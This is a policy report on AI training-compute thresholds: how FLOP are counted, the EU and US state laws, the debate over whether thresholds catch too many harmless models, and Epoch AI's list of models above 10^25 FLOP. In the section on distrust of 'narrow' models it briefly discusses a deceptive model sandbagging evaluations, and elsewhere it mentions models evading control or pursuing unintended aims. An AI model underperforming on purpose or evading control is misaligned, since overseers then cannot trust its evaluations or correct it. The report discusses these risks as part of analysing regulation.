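# Large-compute AI models with narrow or contained risk: how often training-compute thresholds catch too much

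## What a compute threshold is and how it can catch too much

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law gives an AI model or its developer a special regulatory status. The European Union's AI Act uses one to decide which models carry extra duties. California, New York and Illinois use one to decide which models count as "frontier models". The extra duties concern rare, very large harms. In the EU, a developer above the threshold has to evaluate its model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The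 incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic used to train a model and doesn't measure danger directly. It can therefore catch a model that took an enormous amount of computation to train but could do little harm on that scale. A video generator may be one example. Experts disagree about how often this happens and how much it matters.

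### Counting the arithmetic

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network. Training exposes the network to data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Every adjustment takes additions and multiplications, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

This total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest academic defence of such rules, illustrates the difference with an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. The chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed adds up to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is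 why developers use thousands of chips at once.

Developers can estimate the total in two ways, both of which appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). One starts from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two needed to process the token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The Commission applies the formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That model is small, and its training compute is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with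 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The other formula starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak reached in practice. The Commission's example is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's later H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a little over 23 days.

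Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens suits dense language models, in which every parameter helps process every token. The hardware formula works for anything that runs on chips, so it is more useful for video or robotics models. The Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. That margin could determine whether a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the EU's 10^25 threshold, but a model estimated at 5 × 10^25 would be above it either way. Deciding what to count is harder than doing the multiplication, because the EU's cumulative total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating some synthetic data, as well as the main training run.

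### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it can do at least as much as the best models available. This presumption classifies it as a systemic-risk model. The duties on such models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers on 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Amendments postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that they left the obligations for general-purpose models unchanged. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still has the 10^25 figure.

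The American figure, 10^26 operations, is ten times higher. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. State legislators then adopted it. New York's RAISE Act originally combined it with a cost test of more than $100 million in compute, but the final version follows California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois copied the same number, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

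| Law | Threshold | Status above it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | more than 10^25 FLOP | presumed systemic-risk model | in force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | frontier model | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | frontier model | enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |
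| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | frontier model | enacted, effective 1 January 2027 |

The three state laws also consider company size, placing their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted this revenue threshold in place of an earlier compute-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The threshold spares small companies from those duties, but not large companies that train harmless models.

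All of these thresholds can change. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The state laws also face some federal pressure. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) describe New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for one federal law instead of a patchwork of state laws.

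### Why legislators chose compute

Compute thresholds are attractive largely because developers reserve chips and budget for compute before training begins. A regulator who wants a developer to protect a model from theft during training has to know which models matter before training ends. Nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the number of users is known only after release. The AI Act relies on developers' advance knowledge of compute by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it, which may be before training begins.

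Training compute is also easy to measure. The European Commission values it because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify usage without seeing a model's design or data. They also note that a developer cannot easily cheat by using less compute, since with given methods a smaller run generally produces a weaker model, whereas a benchmark score is easier to lower on purpose. Training cost also rises with compute. They estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips and excluding staff and earlier experiments. Most universities and small firms would therefore stay below either threshold, although falling chip prices bring these thresholds within reach of more of them each year.

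California's legislators wrote similar preferences into SB 53. When the Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, it has to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A proposal to replace the threshold with capability testing would have to address all three points.

These administrative reasons explain why compute is convenient, but they would hold even if it had nothing to do with danger. The substantive reason is that compute correlates with capability, and capability with risk. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands, and more people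 will come to depend on it.

Each link in that chain is imprecise. Some abilities have worsened with scale, at least for a time, and others seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but still judge it the best available for initial filtering. They want the threshold to select models for notification and closer testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards each model needs. On that view, the method is expected to catch some harmless models, which is tolerable as long as crossing the threshold leads to an examination and not straight to a full set of permanent restrictions.

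The correlation is also much better established for general models than for specialised ones. Heim and Koessler found little literature on scaling for biological tools such as protein-structure predictors, and they thought data quality mattered much more for these tools than for general models. A large compute total is therefore weaker evidence about a specialised model than about a chatbot, and many of the complaints about over-inclusion are based on this difference.

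### The two errors of a fixed line

A speed limit has the same structure. Suppose a town limits its main street to 50 km/h because fast driving injures people. A careful driver doing 58 on a dry, empty street at four in the morning breaks the rule but endangers almost nobody. This is over-inclusion, where a rule captures someone who lacks the feature it was written to address. The rule can also miss dangerous cases, which is called under-inclusion. For example, someone doing 45 in fog as children leave school may endanger them while staying within the limit.

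Both errors arise because the town regulates speed as a proxy for danger. A camera can measure speed, but danger also depends on weather, traffic, brakes and attention, so any limit will misclassify some drivers. Raising the limit to 60 frees the early driver but also lets through more drivers who are dangerous. The town could instead require people to "drive safely" and leave judges to decide each case afterwards, but then drivers would not know in advance what the law allows, and enforcement would cost far more.

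Legislators face the same trade-off when they decide where to set a compute threshold. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier of AI development at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold below that range would leave a wide margin of safety but catch the largest number of harmless models, while one above it would catch only a few very advanced models and might miss risky ones. They also estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If the largest training runs keep growing at that pace, they will be sixteen times larger in two years, and a threshold set at today's frontier will be well below the new one and cover many ordinary models. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below the threshold. An unchanged threshold can therefore catch more harmless models and miss more risky ones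 over the same period.

Whether a threshold covers a model by mistake depends on which harms it is meant to address. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which is broader than California's standard of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A video generator that could flood an election with convincing fakes might meet the EU's definition but not California's. This report uses the narrower standard, so "over-inclusion" means that a threshold covers a model that poses little catastrophic risk.

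### Definition, trigger and exit

A wrongly caught model can leave a law's scope at three places, and people often misjudge over-inclusion because they look at only one.

The EU threshold applies only to general-purpose AI models and the state thresholds only to foundation models, and both definitions require some breadth of ability. For example, the European Commission does not count a model trained on 10^24 FLOP as general-purpose if the only thing it can do competently is transcribe speech. By the same reasoning, training it with a hundred times more compute would not make it general-purpose.

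The trigger consists of the compute threshold and the rules for what counts towards it. A developer whose model meets the definition can still stay outside the special class if the counted compute is below the threshold.

The exit is a way to contest the result for a single model. Under the AI Act, a provider can argue when it notifies the Commission that its model does not present systemic risks despite its compute, but the provider must produce the evidence. California's law has no such exit, so any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, whatever its abilities. The yearly review can only recommend changing the definition for all models.

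A model can be excluded by a law's definitions or by a regulator's decision, and the difference matters in practice. A developer that reads the definition and concludes that its model is too narrow to be covered can disregard the threshold, though it bears the risk of having misread the law. A developer whose model is covered has to persuade a regulator to exclude it. Counting every large training run in the world would overstate how often thresholds catch too much, because the count would include models that the definitions already exclude.

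The allegation of over-inclusion covers quite different kinds of model:

- Recommender systems, which choose what users see on a website, and models that steer cars or robots may consume a great deal of compute in learning one kind of task.
- Image and video generators produce pictures and film, which would seem to give an attacker little help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer.
- Domain-specialised models, built for a field such as law or medicine, may have few dangerous abilities outside that field.
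- Inefficiently trained models may have spent their compute on poor data or outdated methods, and so be weaker than their totals suggest.
- Models behind the frontier may exceed a threshold that legislators chose when the same amount of compute bought the best model in the world.
- Heavily safeguarded models reach the public only through filters and access controls that are meant to block dangerous uses.
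- Internal-only models never reach outside users, and while Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, reads the EU rules as generally leaving internal research models out, California's law requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using frontier models internally.

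## Three views of how serious over-inclusion is

Most writers on compute thresholds accept that any threshold will catch some harmless models, but they disagree about how much this matters. Some tolerate these errors because they think crossing a threshold leads only to a closer look at the model. Others think compute is such a poor guide to risk that legislators should rely on something else. A third group doubts that the supposedly harmless models are harmless, since the evidence usually comes from the company that built them.

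### A filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler acknowledge early in their paper that some high-compute models "may pose minimal concerns" and that a low threshold may be over-inclusive. They still defend thresholds as a first filter, on the principle that the burden of a legal duty should match the quality of the measurement behind it. A crude measurement can justify only light, provisional duties, so more burdensome and lasting ones have to wait for test results.

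They also allow some precautions at this early stage, including strong security against theft, as long as the company can drop them once testing shows they were unnecessary.

Suppose a company trains a legal model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this scheme, it notifies the regulator, secures the model and tests whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the results fall below the level of concern, the company can relax its security and stop repeating the tests. The extra burden from over-inclusion is then one round of paperwork and testing. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the model wasn't a case of over-inclusion.

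Regulators in other fields already work this way. Heim and Koessler point to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and does a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The platform rule is the closer parallel to a compute threshold because a large user base or compute total, unlike a contaminant, is not harmful in itself and is only a reason to investigate.

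*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes what should happen after the first check. It distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds, which specify abilities that call for extra safeguards, and from risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm. Other industries use risk thresholds with some confidence. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

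Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable to rely on directly, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to base most decisions on capabilities. Their criteria for acceptable risk don't include compute. On this account, a regulator who asks for tests on a harmless model above the compute threshold hasn't made an error yet, because the regulator hasn't judged the model dangerous.

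Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, reach the same position from the legal side. They call for a threshold that works as a filter and a trigger, and for an updating procedure that includes periodic reviews of whether the threshold has become over- or under-inclusive. They cite a survey in which every US agency questioned said that such reviews had improved its rules at least some of the time, and agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law set a clear interval. They also suggest adding a second criterion to the compute count. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have combined a compute threshold with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million.

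These three papers have overlapping authors, so they are not independent opinions. Heim also co-wrote the article with Pistillo, and Koessler co-wrote the other two. Heim's position was stable, since the published version of the Pistillo article mentions President Trump's January 2025 revocation of the federal threshold and still recommends compute as the initial filter.

Support from outside this group tends to depend on how light the duties are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules about process, such as registering a model with the government, from rules that stop companies deploying certain models in certain ways. It defends compute thresholds for process rules because such rules often have no substantial downside. For restrictions on deployment, it recommends careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

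The same distinction limits how far the filter argument can justify current laws. Most of the EU's extra duties are forms of scrutiny, but the duties to reduce risks and secure the model go further. Heim and Koessler want the EU's codes of practice, which tell providers how they can comply, to make those heavier duties depend on test results. They also welcome the provider's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, because that right completes the two-stage design. California's law includes no such right, so the filter argument justifies it only if its duties are light enough to impose on a harmless model indefinitely.

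### Why the tests come second

Heim and Koessler compared eleven possible metrics to explain why a law shouldn't start with capability tests, even if those tests are the better guide. Six of the metrics appear below with the grades they gave. "Effective compute" means training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that an efficiently trained model counts as if its developer had used more compute.

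| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | medium | high | high | yes |
| Number of parameters | low to medium | high | medium | yes |
| Capability tests | medium to high | medium | low to medium | no |
| Effective compute | medium to high | medium | medium | no |
| Number of users | high for some risks, low for others | high | high | no |
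| Risk estimates | high | low | medium | yes |

The grades are the authors' first-pass judgements, not measurements. Their "medium" for compute's correlation with risk looks generous, given that they also describe it as very crude. Still, the table shows that compute does best on every criterion except correlation with risk, which matters most for over-inclusion.

Pistillo and colleagues give further reasons not to rely on capability tests alone. The two main kinds of test are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that produce a score, and red-teaming, a more open-ended search by people trying to draw out harmful behaviour. Benchmark questions can leak into the training data, small changes in wording can change a score, and the ranking of models can depend on which benchmark is used. Red-teaming is more thorough, but it is expensive, has no standard method, and may require far more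 access than developers want to give.

Another difficulty with using capability tests to lift the burden on harmless models is that someone has to decide which models to test. Testing all of them would extend the burden to developers whose models now fall below the threshold. Testing only some would require an easy preliminary measure for choosing them, and compute already serves that purpose.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* predicts that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because those have consistently been the most advanced language models and leading companies are still pursuing scale. This is a good reason to watch the largest models, but it is weak evidence about over-inclusion, because the first dangerous models could all be large while most large models remained harmless.

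Heim and Koessler also limit their defence of thresholds to general-purpose models. For a specialised field, they would first ask whether performance improves reliably with compute, and how many developers a threshold would cover. Both questions matter in biology, where the revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Tools built for one biological task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, may suit a compute threshold better, but the evidence on how they scale is limited too, and Heim and Koessler remain uncertain.

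So the strongest academic defence of compute thresholds gives little support for applying a general threshold to a very large specialised model.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is the most detailed attack on compute thresholds. Hooker, who then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the model developer Cohere, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

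She begins by pointing out that no policy had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful would meet the European one. The thresholds were therefore a precaution against risks that legislators expected from future models but had not clearly specified.

Hooker next argues that a compute threshold doesn't reliably sort models by ability, because small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, with only about 4.5% as many. On a public leaderboard for openly available models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits cleaner data and better training methods, including distillation, in which a small model learns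 from the outputs of a stronger one. New network designs can change the relationship between compute and performance again.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameter count, while the laws count compute. A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. Under the formula in the European Commission's guidelines, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. None of the large, disappointing models in Hooker's comparisons were among those that Heim and Koessler named in 2024 as exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The comparisons show that extra parameters can be wasted, which is relevant to inefficiently trained models, but they don't show that existing thresholds were catching many such models.

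Hooker also notes that training compute doesn't account for ways developers can improve a finished model, such as having it reason in steps, generate several answers and pick the best, or consult outside documents. She cites research estimating that some of these gains are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Training compute doesn't reflect safety training either, so two models with the same FLOP total get the same legal status even if only one developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests.

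How to count compute is also uncertain. In a mixture-of-experts model, each input passes through only some parts of the network, and the policies Hooker examined didn't specify whether to count the training of every part. She recommends counting all of it, since the final performance depends on all of it. A product may also pass data through a chain of models, none of them powerful. If regulators added up the compute for the whole chain, a modest product could exceed the threshold.

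Hooker's clearest examples of over-inclusion come from differences between kinds of model. A multilingual model has to divide its capacity among languages, so it needs more compute to match a single-language model in any one language. A single threshold may therefore penalise developers who serve more languages. In biology, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American biological threshold by a factor of six, but Hooker judged that neither it nor similar models nearing the threshold clearly posed a different risk from earlier ones. Setting a separate threshold for each field would create a loophole, because under the American definition a developer could keep biological data below half of the training set and be subject to the much higher general threshold instead.

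The last step in Hooker's argument is that legislators would need to know which dangerous abilities appear at which level of compute to justify a particular threshold. The best-supported scaling laws predict a model's error on text rather than its abilities, and many of them rest on fewer than a hundred data points. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly smoothly over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others have improved erratically. Hooker concludes that nobody can yet say whether a given threshold is in the right place.

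Most of Hooker's argument is about dangerous models that a threshold would miss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats her conclusion and supports it with improvements made after training, distillation, and fine-tuning that typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. All three allow capable models to stay below a threshold, but none shows that a model above it is harmless. Readers who cite Hooker on over-inclusion are better served by her multilingual and biological examples, which are relevant to it.

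Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and doesn't accurately represent the laws that use them. They nonetheless cite her when they describe compute as a crude proxy. The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest, because Hooker would keep compute as one component of an index of risk, alongside general performance and tests for the specific dangers that worry a government. Auditors would then examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, so the threshold would move with the field. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers based on her essay, also recommends thresholds that move, along with clearer rules for counting FLOP and complementary or alternative ways of choosing models for scrutiny. Cohere builds models, so it has an interest in which models the rules cover.

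A percentile rule would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it could make over-inclusion permanent, because some models will always be in the top 10 percent, even in a year when every model is safe. Hooker also suggests comparing models within groups, such as general-purpose and domain-specialised ones. That would prevent ordinary chatbots from pushing a risky biology model out of the top ranks, but it would also guarantee scrutiny for the highest-ranked models in a group that contained nothing dangerous. A developer planning a training run also couldn't be sure whether the rule would cover its model, because that would depend partly on what its competitors released.

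### Regulating companies or uses instead

In a 2025 paper on entity-based regulation for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for placing duties on the large companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than on individual models.

This would avoid much of the classification problem. Security against theft, the handling of unreleased models and the honesty of safety reports depend on how a company behaves, and they don't change with each training run. A regulator could examine those practices once, without having to decide whether the company's latest video generator was dangerous enough to be covered. A film studio that trained one very large video model would stay outside the rules if the law defined covered companies by their work on frontier AI.

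That proviso raises the same difficulty, because the law needs a test for which companies count, and revenue or research spending is also a proxy. A spending test might cover a wealthy company that trains only recommender systems and miss a small company with a dangerous model. The American state laws combine the two approaches through their revenue test, but compute still decides which developers they cover at all.

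Other rules also depend on compute. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses proposals to make data centres verify their customers' identities. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so the proposals generally use a compute threshold to limit the duty to the biggest customers. A capability test can't replace the threshold because the customer hasn't trained the model yet.

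Rules on uses have wider support, including among defenders of thresholds. Heim and Koessler think that most duties in a complete system of AI law shouldn't depend on compute. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, so they would regulate that use. They would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size. Rules on uses help less when the risk is that someone steals a model before it has been put to use, which is one of the risks that led legislators to adopt compute thresholds.

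### Distrust of "narrow" and "contained"

Critics who call training-compute thresholds over-inclusive assume that someone can recognise a harmless model. Several authors give reasons to doubt this, often while arguing for something else.

One reason is that tests are better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. A tester who fails to get a model to write working attack code may have used the wrong prompt. Heim and Koessler expect evaluations to produce many false negatives for this reason, and Pistillo and colleagues make the same point. A provider that calls its model narrow is claiming that the model lacks certain abilities, which is the hardest kind of claim to verify.

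The provider also has a stake in the evaluation results. It can choose which evaluations to run or train the model to do badly on the ones that count. Heim and Koessler also consider that a deceptive model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Labels based on training data offer little protection. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that can work with biological sequences although such sequences weren't their main training data. She uses them to show how a developer could evade a threshold for biology. They are also a reason not to infer what a model can do from the field it was trained for.

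A model that is narrow now may not stay narrow. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the compute used in the main training run. For a model at the EU threshold, that would be 10^23 FLOP, or roughly $70,000 at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed. Anyone with a copy of the model could afford to fine-tune it for a new purpose, though this may fail if the model lacks the underlying knowledge. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and similar improvements before they judge what a model can do. Testing the product only as the company sells it would miss abilities that these changes could add.

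Claims of containment raise a separate problem, because a law that counted users would treat a model kept inside the company as safe. Heim and Koessler note that user numbers may not track two important dangers: that someone steals the model before release, and that it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Filters on a public service don't stop a thief who has the model itself from misusing it. California's legislators accepted part of this reasoning when they extended risk assessment to internal use.

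*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes this view furthest, proposing compute thresholds as triggers for pausing AI development. It argues that the failure modes of advanced AI are poorly understood and perhaps impossible to predict, and that capability evaluations "fail to address unknown failure modes". It therefore rejects evaluations as the primary threshold and uses compute, which regulators can at least count. On this reasoning, catching some harmless models is acceptable because it avoids relying on tests that cover only known dangers.

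Taken that far, the argument is too broad. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could also have unknown failure modes, so they can't by themselves explain why one model should face restrictions and another shouldn't. And if no test can ever show that a model is safe enough, a provider's right to contest its classification is useless. A more moderate version would let providers contest the classification but set a demanding standard. The provider would have to prove that its model is safe enough, outside evaluators would test the model with deep access and after fine-tuning, and the model would stay protected against theft until they had finished. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers have been reluctant to grant such access, which has led many researchers to call for compulsory external evaluation.

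This distrust also creates a problem for those who defend compute as a first filter. They excuse the filter's mistakes because they expect later evaluation to sort the models, but they also say that evaluation can't easily prove that an ability is absent. If regulators take the second point seriously, few harmless models will ever be exempted, and the supposedly temporary burden will become a lasting one. Heim and Koessler don't fully resolve this. Their scheme needs regulators to accept test results at some level of confidence, but they don't specify that level.

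### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement would shrink if people knew more about the models concerned, including how many there are. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler could name one model available in the EU with officially reported compute above 10^25 and three that outsiders estimated to be above it. They thought there might be a handful more. A regulator can review that few individually. The total has since grown, but neither they nor Hooker estimated what share of the models above the threshold is harmless, and the size of the problem depends on that share.

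How serious over-inclusion is also depends on how many harmless models the legal definitions already exclude. If protein models don't count as general-purpose, some of the critics' best examples no longer apply. Hooker's complaint on behalf of the developers of a multilingual chatbot would still apply, because such a chatbot is plainly general-purpose.

For models that remain inside the definitions, the dispute is about whether they are really as narrow or contained as they seem. To test narrowness, researchers can fine-tune a specialised model on dangerous tasks outside its field and compare it with a general model fine-tuned the same way. To test containment, they can check whether unreleased models have been stolen or have caused harm without ever reaching a customer. If specialised models fail the dangerous tasks even after serious attempts to retrain them, blanket distrust will be hard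 to justify, but if they often succeed, many supposed cases of over-inclusion will turn out to have been classified correctly.

Finally, people disagree about what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a model above the threshold causes a catastrophe if it has no extra duties, r the share of that risk that the duties remove, D the damage and c the cost of the duties. Covering the model is worthwhile when

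p × r × D > c

Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 billion in damage, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and the duties remove a tenth of the risk. If the duties cost $100,000, covering the model pays off when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%. If they cost $5 million, the chance has to exceed 5%. These costs are invented for illustration, and a disaster that killed many people would justify acting on a much smaller chance. But two people who agree about how well compute tracks risk could reach opposite conclusions about the same threshold if one assumes it triggers a registration form and the other a permanent programme of testing and security.

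## How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP and what they do

The fullest public count of models above the EU threshold comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the computing power behind AI models. It found 33 publicly disclosed models whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. Thirty are general language or multimodal models, such as chatbots, some of which also handle images or sound. The other three, about 9% of the list, generate video and might be too narrow to cause a catastrophe. All three entries are educated guesses.

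### How Epoch built the list

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch had to find likely candidates and estimate the figure for many of them. It exhaustively reviewed recent releases from seven companies that clearly had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It examined other known developers more briefly. It also checked the top scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

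To find models from lesser-known developers, Epoch counted any language model as a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three early models above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). On Chinese leaderboards, a model only had to beat others known to be just under 10^25 FLOP. This approach suits chatbots because the leaderboards rank them. Image and video generators have no standard benchmark, so Epoch checked the leading services individually.

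Epoch calculated training compute directly when a developer had disclosed enough about the model or the hardware. For many of the best-known models, it had to estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using language models whose compute was known. It then used each curve to estimate a model's compute from its score, and took the median of the estimates. Newer models perform better for the same compute, so Epoch fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It didn't use this method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra compute they use while answering could inflate the estimate of their training compute.

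Epoch checked the method by setting aside models with known compute and estimating their compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the models in the published check were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and the method put two of them above that threshold. One was Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is on the list because of an estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP from benchmark scores, and it would fall below the threshold if that estimate were too high by the average factor.

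### The 33 models by kind

Epoch grades nine of its entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Sorting the list by kind of model gives this breakdown:

| Kind of model | Number | Share | Confidence in the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language or multimodal | 30 | 91% | 9 high-precision, 14 low-precision, 7 speculative |
| Video generators | 3 | 9% | all speculative |
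| Image, audio, biology and game-playing | 0 | 0% | Epoch searched and found none |

The video generators are OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch included them because of their quality and their developers' resources, but gave no compute figure for any of them. The 23 entries on the list that are better than speculative are all general models.

Epoch also identified 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. They include two more video generators, Kling and Seedance. If those two are above the threshold and nothing else changes, video generators make up five of 35 models, or 14%. If instead Sora and both Veo models are below it, the share is zero. The total is more uncertain, because the list would grow to 55 if all 22 models exceeded the threshold.

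Twelve developers produced the 33 models, and OpenAI (eight), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) account for more than half. OpenAI and Google also made all three video generators. If a law wrongly covered Sora or Veo, it would add another model to the workload of a company that already had duties for its chatbots. If Kling or Seedance crossed the threshold, the law might bring a specialist video company under the rules for the first time.

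Epoch counts a model and its later variants as one entry. If a hospital supplier fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest released model on the list, the result would not be a separate entry. The list therefore provides little information about domain-specialised models adapted from large general ones.

### What the list leaves out

The newest entries on Epoch's list date from mid-2025. The list still had 33 models in late November 2026, even though Epoch's wider database had grown to more than 3,700. The list therefore omits more than a year of chatbots and any video generators released in that time.

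Epoch AI's table of language models released up to June 2026 fills some of the gap, with compute estimates for three newer models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25. Adding them brings the count to 36 and lowers the share of video generators to 8%. Epoch AI labels all three estimates speculative, which in its database means the true figure could be 30 times larger or smaller. Grok 4 would exceed 10^25 FLOP even at the bottom of that range, but GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max could be on either side of the threshold.

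The table has no compute figures for leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of them probably exceed the threshold, given the size of their predecessors and their developers' resources, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much. So 36 is better read as a minimum based on models with some public evidence, and it includes a few doubtful cases.

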